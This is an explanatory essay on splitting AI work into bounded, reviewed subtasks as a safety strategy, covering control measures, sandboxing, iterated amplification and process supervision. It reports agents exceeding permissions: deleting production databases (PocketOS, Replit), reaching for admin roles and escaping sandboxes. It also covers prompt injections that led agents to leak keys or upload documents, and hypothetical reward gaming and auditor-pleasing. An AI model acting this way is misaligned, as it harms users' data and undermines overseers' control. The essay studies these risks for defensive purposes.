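# Splitting AI work into short, reviewed tasks as a safety strategy

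## The argument for splitting work into short, checked steps

Task decomposition, as an AI safety strategy, means dividing a large job into short pieces with fixed limits and having a person or another AI model check each piece before anyone uses it. Its supporters hope to get useful work out of AI systems they do not fully trust, since each piece is reviewed and leaves the system little room to do harm.

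Suppose a clinic wants an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and change files, to move its appointment records to a new database. The clinic could give the agent full access to both databases and check only the finished result. Under this strategy, it instead splits the job into four tasks. The agent exports the records to a file, converts the dates from plain text to the format the new system requires, imports the converted file, and switches the booking desk to the new database. Someone checks each result before the next task starts. For example, an IT worker might count the exported records, then compare a sample of the converted dates with the originals. While it converts the dates, the agent can open the exported file but neither database.

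Splitting the job this way is called *decomposition*, though some writers call it *factoring*. Each of the four pieces is a *subtask*, which goes to a single worker, human or AI. A *bounded subtask* has set limits on time, information, permissions and goal. For example, a worker might have an hour to convert the dates, with one file to read, one file to write, and nothing else to do. The *reviewer* is the person or model that accepts, rejects or corrects a result. *Recomposition* means combining the results of the subtasks to complete the whole task. For the clinic, this mostly means passing each result to the next worker. It would take more work if a team of agents had each written one chapter of a manual.

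An entry such as 03/04/2027 means 3 April if the old system put the day first and 4 March if it put the month first, and the exported file may not show which. The order of day and month is a *dependency*, a fact or decision in one subtask that another subtask needs in order to be correct. The *interface* is whatever the worker on one subtask receives from another subtask or learns about it, here the exported file and any note that comes with it. A *self-contained subtask* is one that a worker can do correctly without knowing the larger task. Converting the dates is close to self-contained if the note gives the order, but far from it otherwise.

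### Two uses of the same idea

One use of short, checked steps is to organise the work of agents that act in the world, as the clinic does. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, give it only the files the task needs, and delete it if the result is poor. Giving an employee new keys for every errand would be harder. Organisations already handle high-stakes decisions by writing and reviewing a proposal before carrying it out, and the article predicts that the same routine will work for agents.

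Official and commercial guidance is similar. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends limiting each agent's tools and permissions and requiring human approval at significant points. In one arrangement it describes, the agent asks for approval before writing to a database. Its examples of possible harm include wrong medical appointments. *Predictable task execution*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises developers to give each agent one narrow capability and only the permissions it needs. Some agent software now divides tasks itself. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns a long everyday request into an ordered list of "bounded executable units". Later subtasks inherit the accumulated state of the task, but not the full record of how earlier ones reached it, and a final component combines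 the answers.

Splitting work can also produce the feedback developers use to train a model. This training requires a person or program that can recognise good work, and for some jobs neither can do so reliably. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of designing a public transit system. A person's judgement of two rival designs may be far from the best possible, and waiting to see how a system performs would delay each data point by ten years. They proposed that a person split the question into smaller ones about cost, usefulness and risk, have copies of the model answer those, and combine the answers into a verdict good enough to train on.

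Two terms apply mainly to training. *Outcome supervision* judges or rewards only the final result, while *process supervision* judges or rewards the steps of the work by whether they look right to a supervisor. A developer who trained clinic agents on outcomes might reward every run followed by a month without patient complaints. An agent that deleted the complaints would then earn the same reward as one that moved the records properly. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the risk of such gaming as one of two reasons to prefer process supervision. The other is that outcome data are expensive or impossible to gather for long-range work, such as forecasting over decades. Ought, a non-profit research group, compared process supervision to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers had never seen deploy but expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. It called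 the approach "safety by construction", a strong phrase for a method that requires only that each step look right to a supervisor. Ought expected most real systems to end up somewhere between process and outcome supervision.

*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, distinguishes between splitting up a complex task to carry it out and splitting it up to train an agent to do it. The two uses offer different protection. In the clinic example, the agent has to pass a check to reach the records every time it works. In the training proposal, the checks happen while the model learns. Christiano and his co-authors discard the decomposition after training, and the finished model may then do the whole task at once, in a way that no person has reviewed.

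Training and deployment also require different things from decomposition. For training, Christiano and colleagues need it to help only a little. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, the model has something to learn from. But a clinic that gets 10% more of its appointments right may still get too many wrong. Evidence that decomposition improves training is therefore weak evidence that it makes a deployed agent safe.

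### Where the idea came from

The division of labour is centuries older than computing. Adam Smith described it in 1776 using a pin factory, where one man drew out the wire and another cut it. Christiano and his co-authors explicitly rely on this precedent, since human organisations often do far better than individuals. They expected copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than people, because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics or conflicting preferences. Expecting no conflicting preferences assumes that training has given the copies no aims beyond the question they are given, which is much of what a safety strategy would need to establish.

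Ought turned the proposal into a research programme called *factored cognition*, to study whether hard thinking can be divided into small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question from a branch of physics you have never studied. You can delegate to 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each, and every copy can delegate to 100 more. The second layer alone adds 2,500 hours of work, all done by people who saw only a fragment of the problem. The question is whether any problem would still be out of reach. Ought ran experiments on this for several years, with people and later with language models. In September 2023 it sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, and moved most of its staff there (Ought, 2023).

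### The five premises

Written out, the argument that splitting and checking makes AI work safe has five premises.

1. Limits on a subtask limit the harm that it can do. An agent that can open only the exported file cannot wipe the old database, whether through error or by intent.
2. Large tasks can be divided. Somebody, or some model, can find pieces small enough to bound and check that still add up to the job.
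3. A reviewer can judge a piece. The IT worker who looks at the converted dates will usually notice if they are wrong.
4. Approved pieces make a safe whole. If all four results pass review, the clinic's new database works and no patient loses an appointment.
5. The cost is bearable. The labour, computing and delay that go into dividing and reviewing leave the AI still worth using.

Limits on what each worker can do still do some good if the other premises fail, because a worker without access to the database cannot damage it, however careless the reviewer. But somebody must eventually perform the switch-over, and that subtask cannot be made harmless and still be useful, so the clinic depends on its reviewer for that step.

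The training literature relies most heavily on the premise that large tasks can be divided. Ought described reducing long tasks to short, "independently meaningful" ones as the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. Christiano and his co-authors said their key assumption was that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. As they acknowledged, their experiments did not test whether people can divide real tasks, because a hand-written program divided the tasks, which were five artificial problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph.

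Even sympathetic sources have doubts about the burden on reviewers. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The Understanding AI article gives a first-hand example. While testing a coding agent, its writer often did not understand the commands it asked permission to run, soon found the requests annoying, and began giving blanket permission for common ones. This is only one person's experience, but it shows how frequent requests can lead a reviewer to approve actions without checking them.

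The premises are also in tension. Smaller pieces are easier to limit and judge, but they need more reviews and create more boundaries where a dependency can get lost.

### A simple estimate of the risk

Suppose a job has $n$ steps. Each contains a flaw with probability $p$, and the reviewer misses a flaw with probability $m$. A flaw then gets through any one step with probability $pm$. The step comes out clean with probability $1-pm$, and all $n$ steps do with probability $(1-pm)^n$. The chance that at least one flaw gets through is

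$$1-(1-pm)^n$$

Suppose the clinic belongs to a group of ten, and the agent moves their records one clinic at a time. Four subtasks per clinic make $n=40$. If 5% of steps contain a flaw and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws, the chance $pm$ that a step has an uncaught flaw is 0.5%. The chance that all 40 steps avoid this is $0.995^{40}$, or about 0.82, so the group has a roughly 18% chance of at least one uncaught flaw. Without review, that chance would be 87%. For a single clinic with four reviewed steps, it is 2%.

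Review helps a great deal, but it helps less as the work gets longer. Splitting the work does not by itself change the result of this formula. If the group cuts the same work into 80 steps with a 2.5% flaw rate each, the answer is still 18%. Splitting helps only if workers make fewer mistakes on short pieces, which lowers the total number of flaws, or if reviewers catch a larger share of them, which lowers $m$.

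There is some evidence that shorter tasks reduce mistakes. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two language models the same artificial task at two lengths and scored only the opening steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did those steps less accurately when the task was twice as long. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, which suggests that limiting the information a worker receives also helps. *LEAD* (2026) found that splitting up tasks was necessary for stable work over many steps, but that local errors could not be undone when every step ran with no memory of the others.

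Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, provide the most favourable demonstration so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With twenty disks it takes just over a million moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would expect to go wrong after about a hundred. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. If each call errs with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong answer to choose, the wrong answer wins with probability

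$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

At $p=1\%$ and a lead of four votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a hundred million, which leaves roughly a 1% chance of any error in the whole million moves. The researchers' system finished the puzzle without a mistake. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. Its rules determine a correct answer for every move, and the researchers took the division into steps as given, which a clinic could not do. The vote also works only if repeated calls do not tend to make the same mistake. The researchers discarded badly formatted answers partly because those seemed likely to share errors.

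The formula for reviewed work uses one value of $p$ for every step, which is also a simplification. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that a constant failure rate could explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks, as it would if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Ord withdrew the suggestion in 2026, concluding that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao then showed that the usual data cannot support that conclusion either, because a constant rate within each task produces the same curve if some tasks are harder than others. The single $p$ is best treated as a rough average.

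Catching a flaw also does not guarantee a repair, although the formula requires one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 29 of them, an agent, tool or checker had flagged something wrong, but the response never fully removed the error. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief. The researchers selected runs that had failed, so successful repairs had little chance to appear. The result therefore shows how repair goes wrong, but not how often.

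More importantly, the formula holds only if errors are independent and every flaw lies inside a single step.

#### Independent errors

Suppose the clinic group adds a second reviewer who also misses 10% of flaws. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, both miss a given flaw 1% of the time, and the overall risk drops from 18% to 2%. If the second reviewer instead misses half of the flaws the first one misses, the risk drops only to about 9.5%. The second check adds less in this case because the reviewers make *correlated errors*, which are errors that tend to occur together.

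AI models have correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even across different companies and designs, so better models will not necessarily fix the problem. When one model graded another, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. If a clinic measures its reviewer's miss rate on mistakes planted by staff, and then has the reviewer check work by a similar model, its value of $m$ will probably be too low.

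Errors can also cluster across steps. If the agent misreads the date order at one clinic, it may well do the same at all ten. For a given $p$, clustering lowers the chance that anything goes wrong but makes the result far worse when something does. The formula gives the chance of at least one flaw but doesn't measure the resulting damage.

#### Flaws that lie inside no step

Patients keep booking while the agent works, and any appointment added to the old database between the export and the switch-over is missing from the new one. The clinic loses a morning's bookings this way, even though a reviewer would be right to approve all four results: the exported file was complete when the agent made it, the dates are right, the import matches the file, and the new database is running.

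Failures of this type occur in real systems. In ten of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trouble began when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the task, so the agents worked on the wrong question. Checkers approved wrong results in 44 runs, including six in which a corrupted handoff had led the checker to review an answer to the wrong question. The exact counts may be imprecise because an AI model did the classifying under a written protocol, and no human checked a sample. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a related error, in which an agent understands the goal but divides it badly, leaving out a prerequisite or putting steps in the wrong order. It calls the resulting plans "locally plausible but globally harmful".

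A small change to the formula makes room for such flaws. Let $q$ be the chance that the division itself contains one that no step's reviewer is in a position to see. The risk becomes

$$1-(1-q)(1-pm)^n$$

If $q$ is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the clinic group's risk rises from 18% to 26%. Better review of the steps lowers this risk, but even a reviewer who misses nothing can't bring it below 10%.

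## What limits on time, information and permissions prevent

According to the first premise, the harm an uncaught flaw can do depends on the limits set on the subtask. Limits on time, information, permissions and goal each prevent some harms but not others.

### The four limits

A limit on running time, whether in minutes or in actions, helps prevent harms that take many steps, but not those that take only one. An agent that gradually loses track of its instructions has less time to stray, and one with a long plan of its own has to finish it before the limit. The protection weakens if anything carries over to the next task. Anthropic's engineering article *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a growing share of what agents work from persists between sessions, for example in memory files and saved workspaces. If a malicious instruction gets into one of these, it loads again every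 time the agent starts. If the clinic's agent keeps a file of notes, ten one-hour tasks can amount to a single ten-hour task.

Limits on information keep an agent from acting on secrets or leaking them. Drexler (2019) pointed out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however the components encode their messages to one another, so this limit would hold even if several agents were secretly cooperating. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to passwords and access keys. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt containing an instruction to send such keys to an outsider, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A monitor looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user. An agent without access to the keys could not have sent them.

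But a language model retains knowledge from its training, so the clinic can withhold its patients' names from the agent but not general knowledge of databases. Withholding too much also causes mistakes, since an agent that doesn't know whether the day or the month comes first in a date may guess.

Permissions determine what a worker can read, change, delete or send. They block an action whatever the reason for it, which makes them the most direct protection against irreversible harm. They don't improve the work they allow. An agent that can write only one file can still fill it with wrong dates, and the next worker will import them. Permissions can also allow more than they appear to. Anthropic let one of its agents contact only approved internet addresses, including the company's own. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents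 to a stranger's account at Anthropic's address. The restriction worked as designed, but permission to contact the address also allowed the agent to do anything that anyone can do there.

A limit on the goal defines what the worker should achieve and where it should stop. An agent that only has to convert some dates has little use for extra computing power and no reason to resist deletion afterwards. But this limit is harder to enforce than limits on time or permissions. A clock can end a session and a server can refuse a request, but a goal has to come from training or written instructions, and the agent decides how to pursue it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude had the narrow goal of setting up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and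 an automated check stopped it.

### Bounded services and long-running agents

Drexler's report, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies these limits to advanced AI as a whole. Drexler pictured a large collection of AI services, rather than the single superhuman agent with its own goals that many writers on AI risk had imagined. Each service would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One might translate documents and another design spacecraft. Because developing new services would itself be a service, the collection could eventually cover any task, even if no single service could.

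The safety argument is that self-preservation and acquiring resources are useful indefinitely to an agent with open-ended aims, but only slow down a service that has to deliver a result and stop. Drexler expected competition to reinforce this, because developers optimising a component for speed and cost would remove whatever does not serve its task, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This reasoning about competition is more convincing for a specialised translation system than for today's agents, where one general-purpose model does thousands of different jobs and a little off-task reasoning barely affects speed or cost.

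Drexler also thought there was little reason to build the riskier kind of agent, because customers value the translation or the spacecraft itself. He expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are high, speed matters less and they can evaluate the advice.

The main objection is that users will want agents that do a whole job, and developers will build them. Somebody has to choose the services, pass results between them and notice when the plan is failing. An AI that did this well would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, which the services model was meant to make unnecessary. Drexler conceded part of this, writing that people "will want AI systems that plan and act in the world", and claimed only that the model mitigates the problem of controlling such agents.

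Since then, demand has favoured longer runs. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight. These agents still pursue goals that people set and stop when the job is done, so they are closer to Drexler's task-focused agents than to open-ended ones. But few users seem to want short runs for their own sake, and keeping tasks short has drawbacks.

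One response is to limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without a human. Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, proposed this in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, arguing that rules based on the computing power used in training miss agents whose abilities come from reasoning while they work. Each action may be harmless alone, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is harmless. In the simplest version of the rule, agents may take $T$ consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. Developers would submit a list of the permitted actions, the maximum length of a run, and the evidence that shorter runs are safe.

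That evidence would be hard to collect. An agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them into 3.2 million sequences of five, and each additional step multiplies that number by 20. Testers could try only a sample of these sequences, which might well miss a harmful plan. Osogami offers the rule as a baseline for further research.

Splitting a project could also get around such a rule. A hundred subtasks of ten actions each would all pass a limit of ten, even if together they did something the limit was meant to prevent. Osogami proposes counting the joint actions of cooperating agents as one connected whole, which a central controller could track. He has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. He also assumes that designers can identify any action that is dangerous by itself and leave it off the list of permitted actions, so his proposal depends on permissions already being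 well limited.

Another response is to make limited systems attractive enough that people choose them. *Bounded AI might be viable*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, proposes systems that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints on what they do there. An AI laboratory assistant, for example, might search the literature for drug candidates, then design and run tests on them. A trusted person or a non-AI program would assess each experiment before it was run, and the assistant would lack the skills to manipulate people or copy itself elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already provides large benefits within a narrow domain.

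The proposal needs a range of AI abilities broad enough to be valuable but too narrow to be dangerous. Mateusz acknowledges that this range may not exist and that useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in many fields, including medical research and safety-critical software. AI safety research as a whole can't be automated this way because people understand the field too poorly to set the bounds, though some of its subtasks might qualify. The case for optimism rested partly on the uneven abilities of models at the time. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer PhD-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe optimally. Such gaps tend to close as models improve, so they are a poorer basis for a safety limit than locking the laboratory's equipment, which only requires that the assistant be unable to bypass the lock.

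### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live production database that customers relied on, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

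The agent used an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. He had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete databases. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. Crane blames Railway, writing that it offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process of creating one did not make the choice obvious.

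*An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that the deletion went through without a confirmation prompt and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere, which took about half an hour once its chief executive was in touch with Crane.

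The task was small and its goal was narrow. A shorter time limit would not have helped, because no useful coding task takes less than nine seconds. A cap on consecutive actions might have interrupted the search for a token, but the deletion itself was a single action. The agent was also instructed in writing not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

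Limits on information are a more complicated case. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the action, but if this one is accurate, the agent didn't know that the volume held live data. It also had a token that it should never have had. Because the token was secret information that granted access, hiding it would have limited both the agent's information and its permissions.

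A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent believed. A delay would have made it a minor incident. Deletions through Railway's website already waited 48 hours before becoming final, but the agent's request went through an older route with no delay. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

A similar incident in July 2025 led to similar repairs. An agent made by the coding company Replit deleted data from a customer's production database during development work. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and improving its tools for restoring earlier versions. It also began work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing live code.

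### Approving each action or confining the agent

Crane's first demand after the incident was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would probably work for a rare and drastic action like deleting a volume, but approval works much less well when an agent asks for it all day.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one permission request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The clinic group's estimate assumed that a reviewer misses 10% of flaws. At the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, the group's risk of at least one uncaught flaw would be 83%, only slightly below the 87% without any review.

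The testers were not working on their own projects, and people guarding their own data may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But its usage data suggest that ordinary users don't read closely either. They approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Most commands are harmless and a plan gives people more to disagree with, so attention explains only part of the gap. Still, people seem to review better when they are asked rarely and about something they understand.

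The automated check is also a form of review, and it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The alternative is to confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a workspace with enforced boundaries, and let it act freely inside. In Claude Code's version, the agent can write only in its project folder and has no network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. A bad command that nobody notices can damage only what is inside the sandbox.

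Confinement also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Sandboxes can also block the security software that companies use to monitor their machines. Anthropic says that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. A reader of the Understanding AI article objected that a sandbox holds only an AI that cannot hack its way out, and that human approval works only against one that cannot persuade people. Both methods could fail against a very capable agent that is trying to cause harm. But the PocketOS evidence shows an agent that makes mistakes or takes reckless shortcuts, and confinement is much more dependable against that kind of agent than a tired person clicking "approve".

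The two methods also combine well. Understanding AI describes how programmers already work on a separate copy of the code, review the changes as a set, and release them to perhaps 1% of users first. Railway's website similarly collects changes to a project and shows the differences before any take effect. An agent's mistakes in such a workspace do little harm, and the reviewer can make one considered decision at the end instead of many hurried ones. Version histories and delayed deletion then let reviewers reverse mistakes they missed. They can't undo the leak of a password or the publication of a medical record, so secrets still need to stay out of the workspace.

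### When a short task is not a safe one

Of the four limits, limits on permissions protect the most. They hold whether the agent is confused, careless or hostile, and they work even if nobody notices the problem in time. Time limits mainly help against drift and long plans, and only if little carries over between tasks.

How long a task takes is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A short task is unsafe if the worker can do something irreversible or find credentials that give more access than the task requires, or if the result takes effect before anyone reviews it. Converting the clinic's dates might take all night, but the worst outcome is a bad file that the IT worker throws away. Switching the booking desk to the new database is more dangerous, even though it might take only one command.

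The clinic can make that command less dangerous by keeping the old database intact, where the agent can't access it, so that staff can switch back. That works well on the first morning, but new bookings are recorded only in the new system, so the mistake becomes harder to undo each day.

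## Training models on steps that people have approved

Limits on permissions restrain an agent regardless of the habits it learned in training. Short, checked steps can also influence those habits if developers train the model on people's judgements of the steps. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in how the model learns from the parts of a task and in whether the task's outcome affects what it learns about the steps.

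### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call their method *iterated amplification*. It trains a model, $X$, with the help of a person, $H$, in repeated rounds:

1. The person takes a question and asks a smaller one that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. The person reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
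4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the combined answer directly, without the smaller questions.
5. The next round uses copies of the improved model, so the person can take on harder questions.

The researchers write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team of the person and the copies. The model learns to imitate the team, and the team then gets better because its copies are better.

One of their five test problems shows how the model builds up its skill. A table sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, and the task is to find where a number ends up after many passes through the table. To find where 5 lands after eight passes, one can ask where it lands after four, and then where that number lands after four more. Once the model can answer questions about four passes, the team can produce training examples for eight, and later for sixteen. At the start the model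 answers at random, so it can't help, but questions about one or two passes require only a look at the table.

The model learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program that divided the questions, depending on the problem. A second model learned to imitate that program and took over most of its work, which would matter a great deal if a person were dividing the questions.

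With no separate measure of success, the model learns what counts as a good answer only from how the person divides questions and weighs the replies. For a transit system, that includes how much money a shorter wait is worth. This is meant to teach the model the person's values along with the skill. But the model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was a little less accurate at each new level of difficulty than the model was at the level below. These losses stayed small on problems with exact answers, though they could grow unnoticed on questions that nobody can check.

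If every round worked perfectly, the model would answer as a person would with help from copies of that person, each of whom could consult further copies, without end. Researchers call this imaginary tree *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is Ought's thought experiment about 100 fast copies, but with no limit on the number of layers. The training aims for the judgement a person would reach with this unlimited help. A real model can only predict what the people in the tree would say, so its abilities are limited by how well it predicts. Even the perfect version would be worth having only if people can divide hard thinking this way and if a tree of trustworthy parts is itself trustworthy.

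*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar method called *recursive reward modelling*, in which the helper models help a person judge a finished result instead of answering parts of the question. For example, a model learning to write novels would get its reward from a reader whose AI assistants summarise the plot and check the grammar. Those assistants would have learned their easier tasks in the same way.

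### Summarising whole books

OpenAI tried these ideas on a realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could not take in a whole book at once because its limit was 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words.

A fixed program cut the book into short passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically ten to thirteen at a time, and the model summarised the combined text. This continued until one summary covered the whole book. Each summary was a fifth to a tenth as long as the text it summarised. Because a passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, the model also received as many of the preceding summaries as would fit in its input.

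The human labellers wrote summaries for the system to imitate, and they compared pairs of machine-written summaries and chose the better one. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries, so they never had to read the book. The researchers estimated that each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read whole books.

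The comparisons were used in *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. The model was rewarded for each subtask separately, so it earned no extra reward for writing a summary of chapter one that would make a later subtask easier.

To test the result, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

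Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because mistakes from every level end up in the final text. Training on the higher levels did little to correct those mistakes. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on entire books was noticeably worse than the one before.

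Many of the summaries read like a list of events. The researchers thought more training at the top level might fix this, but found it hard to do in practice. They were more worried about what gets lost between passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. In a mystery, an early detail may matter only at the end, after a summary has dropped it. A growing love or resentment may be spread over many small moments, none of them important enough for a chapter summary. The researchers suggested that a model could learn to divide books more sensibly than a fixed program does, but doubted that this would help with such scattered details.

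Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it divided into parts. But a person still has to read the book to check a summary properly. The tree of summaries helps a little. A person can trace a suspicious fact in the final summary down through the levels to the passage it came from, but can't find missing facts this way.

### The case for judging steps

In its 2022 case for process supervision, Ought gave the example of an AI system that advises a business on whom to hire and which products to launch. An outcome-based version would train on the company's returns and learn to prefer decisions that looked good in hindsight. A process-based version would learn to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a supervisor who has examined them with the help of AI tools.

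Besides the risk of gaming and the shortage of outcome data, Ought worried that models trained mainly on outcomes would get better at persuasion and designing molecules sooner than at the forecasting and policy work that might help people deal with the consequences. Developers can quickly find out whether a short conversation persuaded somebody or a new molecule is toxic, but not whether a thirty-year forecast was right.

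Ought also argued that outcome-based training is hard to abandon once adopted. A developer whose system is made of understandable parts can almost always raise any single score by training all the parts together on it. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs that people understood, and nobody can inspect them individually. Ought admitted that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained as a whole had replaced more structured ones. It hoped that an advanced process-based system might preserve its own structure by having one part review proposed changes and reject any that made the system harder to understand. A commenter on Ought's article asked why the people running the system would include such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to improve results. The commenter suggested that modular systems might survive for a more ordinary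 reason, because companies can reuse a general-purpose part in many products and share the cost of training it.

In mathematics, judging each step also gave better results, which makes the choice easier for developers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared two scoring models, one trained on feedback about each step of a solution and the other on whether the final answer was right. The researchers generated many solutions to each test problem and took the one that each model ranked highest. The step-trained model's top choice was correct more often, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

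But anyone with enough skill can tell whether a step in a mathematical solution is valid, and OpenAI did not know whether the result would hold in other fields. An earlier DeepMind paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), was more cautious. It found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with less labelling, but that correct reasoning required process feedback or something close to it. It recommended outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The clinic has a fairly good measure for its date conversion, since staff can compare the new dates with patients' appointment letters, but it has none for a ten-year plan to reorganise its services.

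### Objections from Byrnes and Vendrov

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that a supervisor learns less from approving each step than it seems. He imagines a model working on cheaper laser sensors for cars, which thinks before printing each step. He says it is "almost a shell game" to call this process-based, because the printed steps look like a process that a person can follow, but each one results from thinking that nobody has inspected.

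Byrnes was examining a version of the idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which the model may think for hours in isolation before it proposes an action. Auditors judge some of the proposals before anybody carries them out, and each judgement changes only what the model does between the previous proposal and this one. Byrnes accepted that this solves one problem. Under outcome supervision, a model might gain a little money or influence without anybody noticing, do better at its task as a result, and learn to do it again more boldly. Karnofsky's version never rewards the effects of real actions, so it can't reinforce that behaviour.

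The remaining problem is that training also shapes how the model thinks. Better thinking leads to better-rated proposals, so training encourages the model to plan ahead, invent strategies and work out what the auditor will like. Byrnes expected the model to also acquire some preferences about the more distant future, because an auditor's opinion depends partly on a proposal's likely consequences. A model with such preferences could do well in every audit and still act on them in a situation unlike any in training. Karnofsky thought this noticeably less likely than a model learning bad aims from training that rewarded unintended outcomes.

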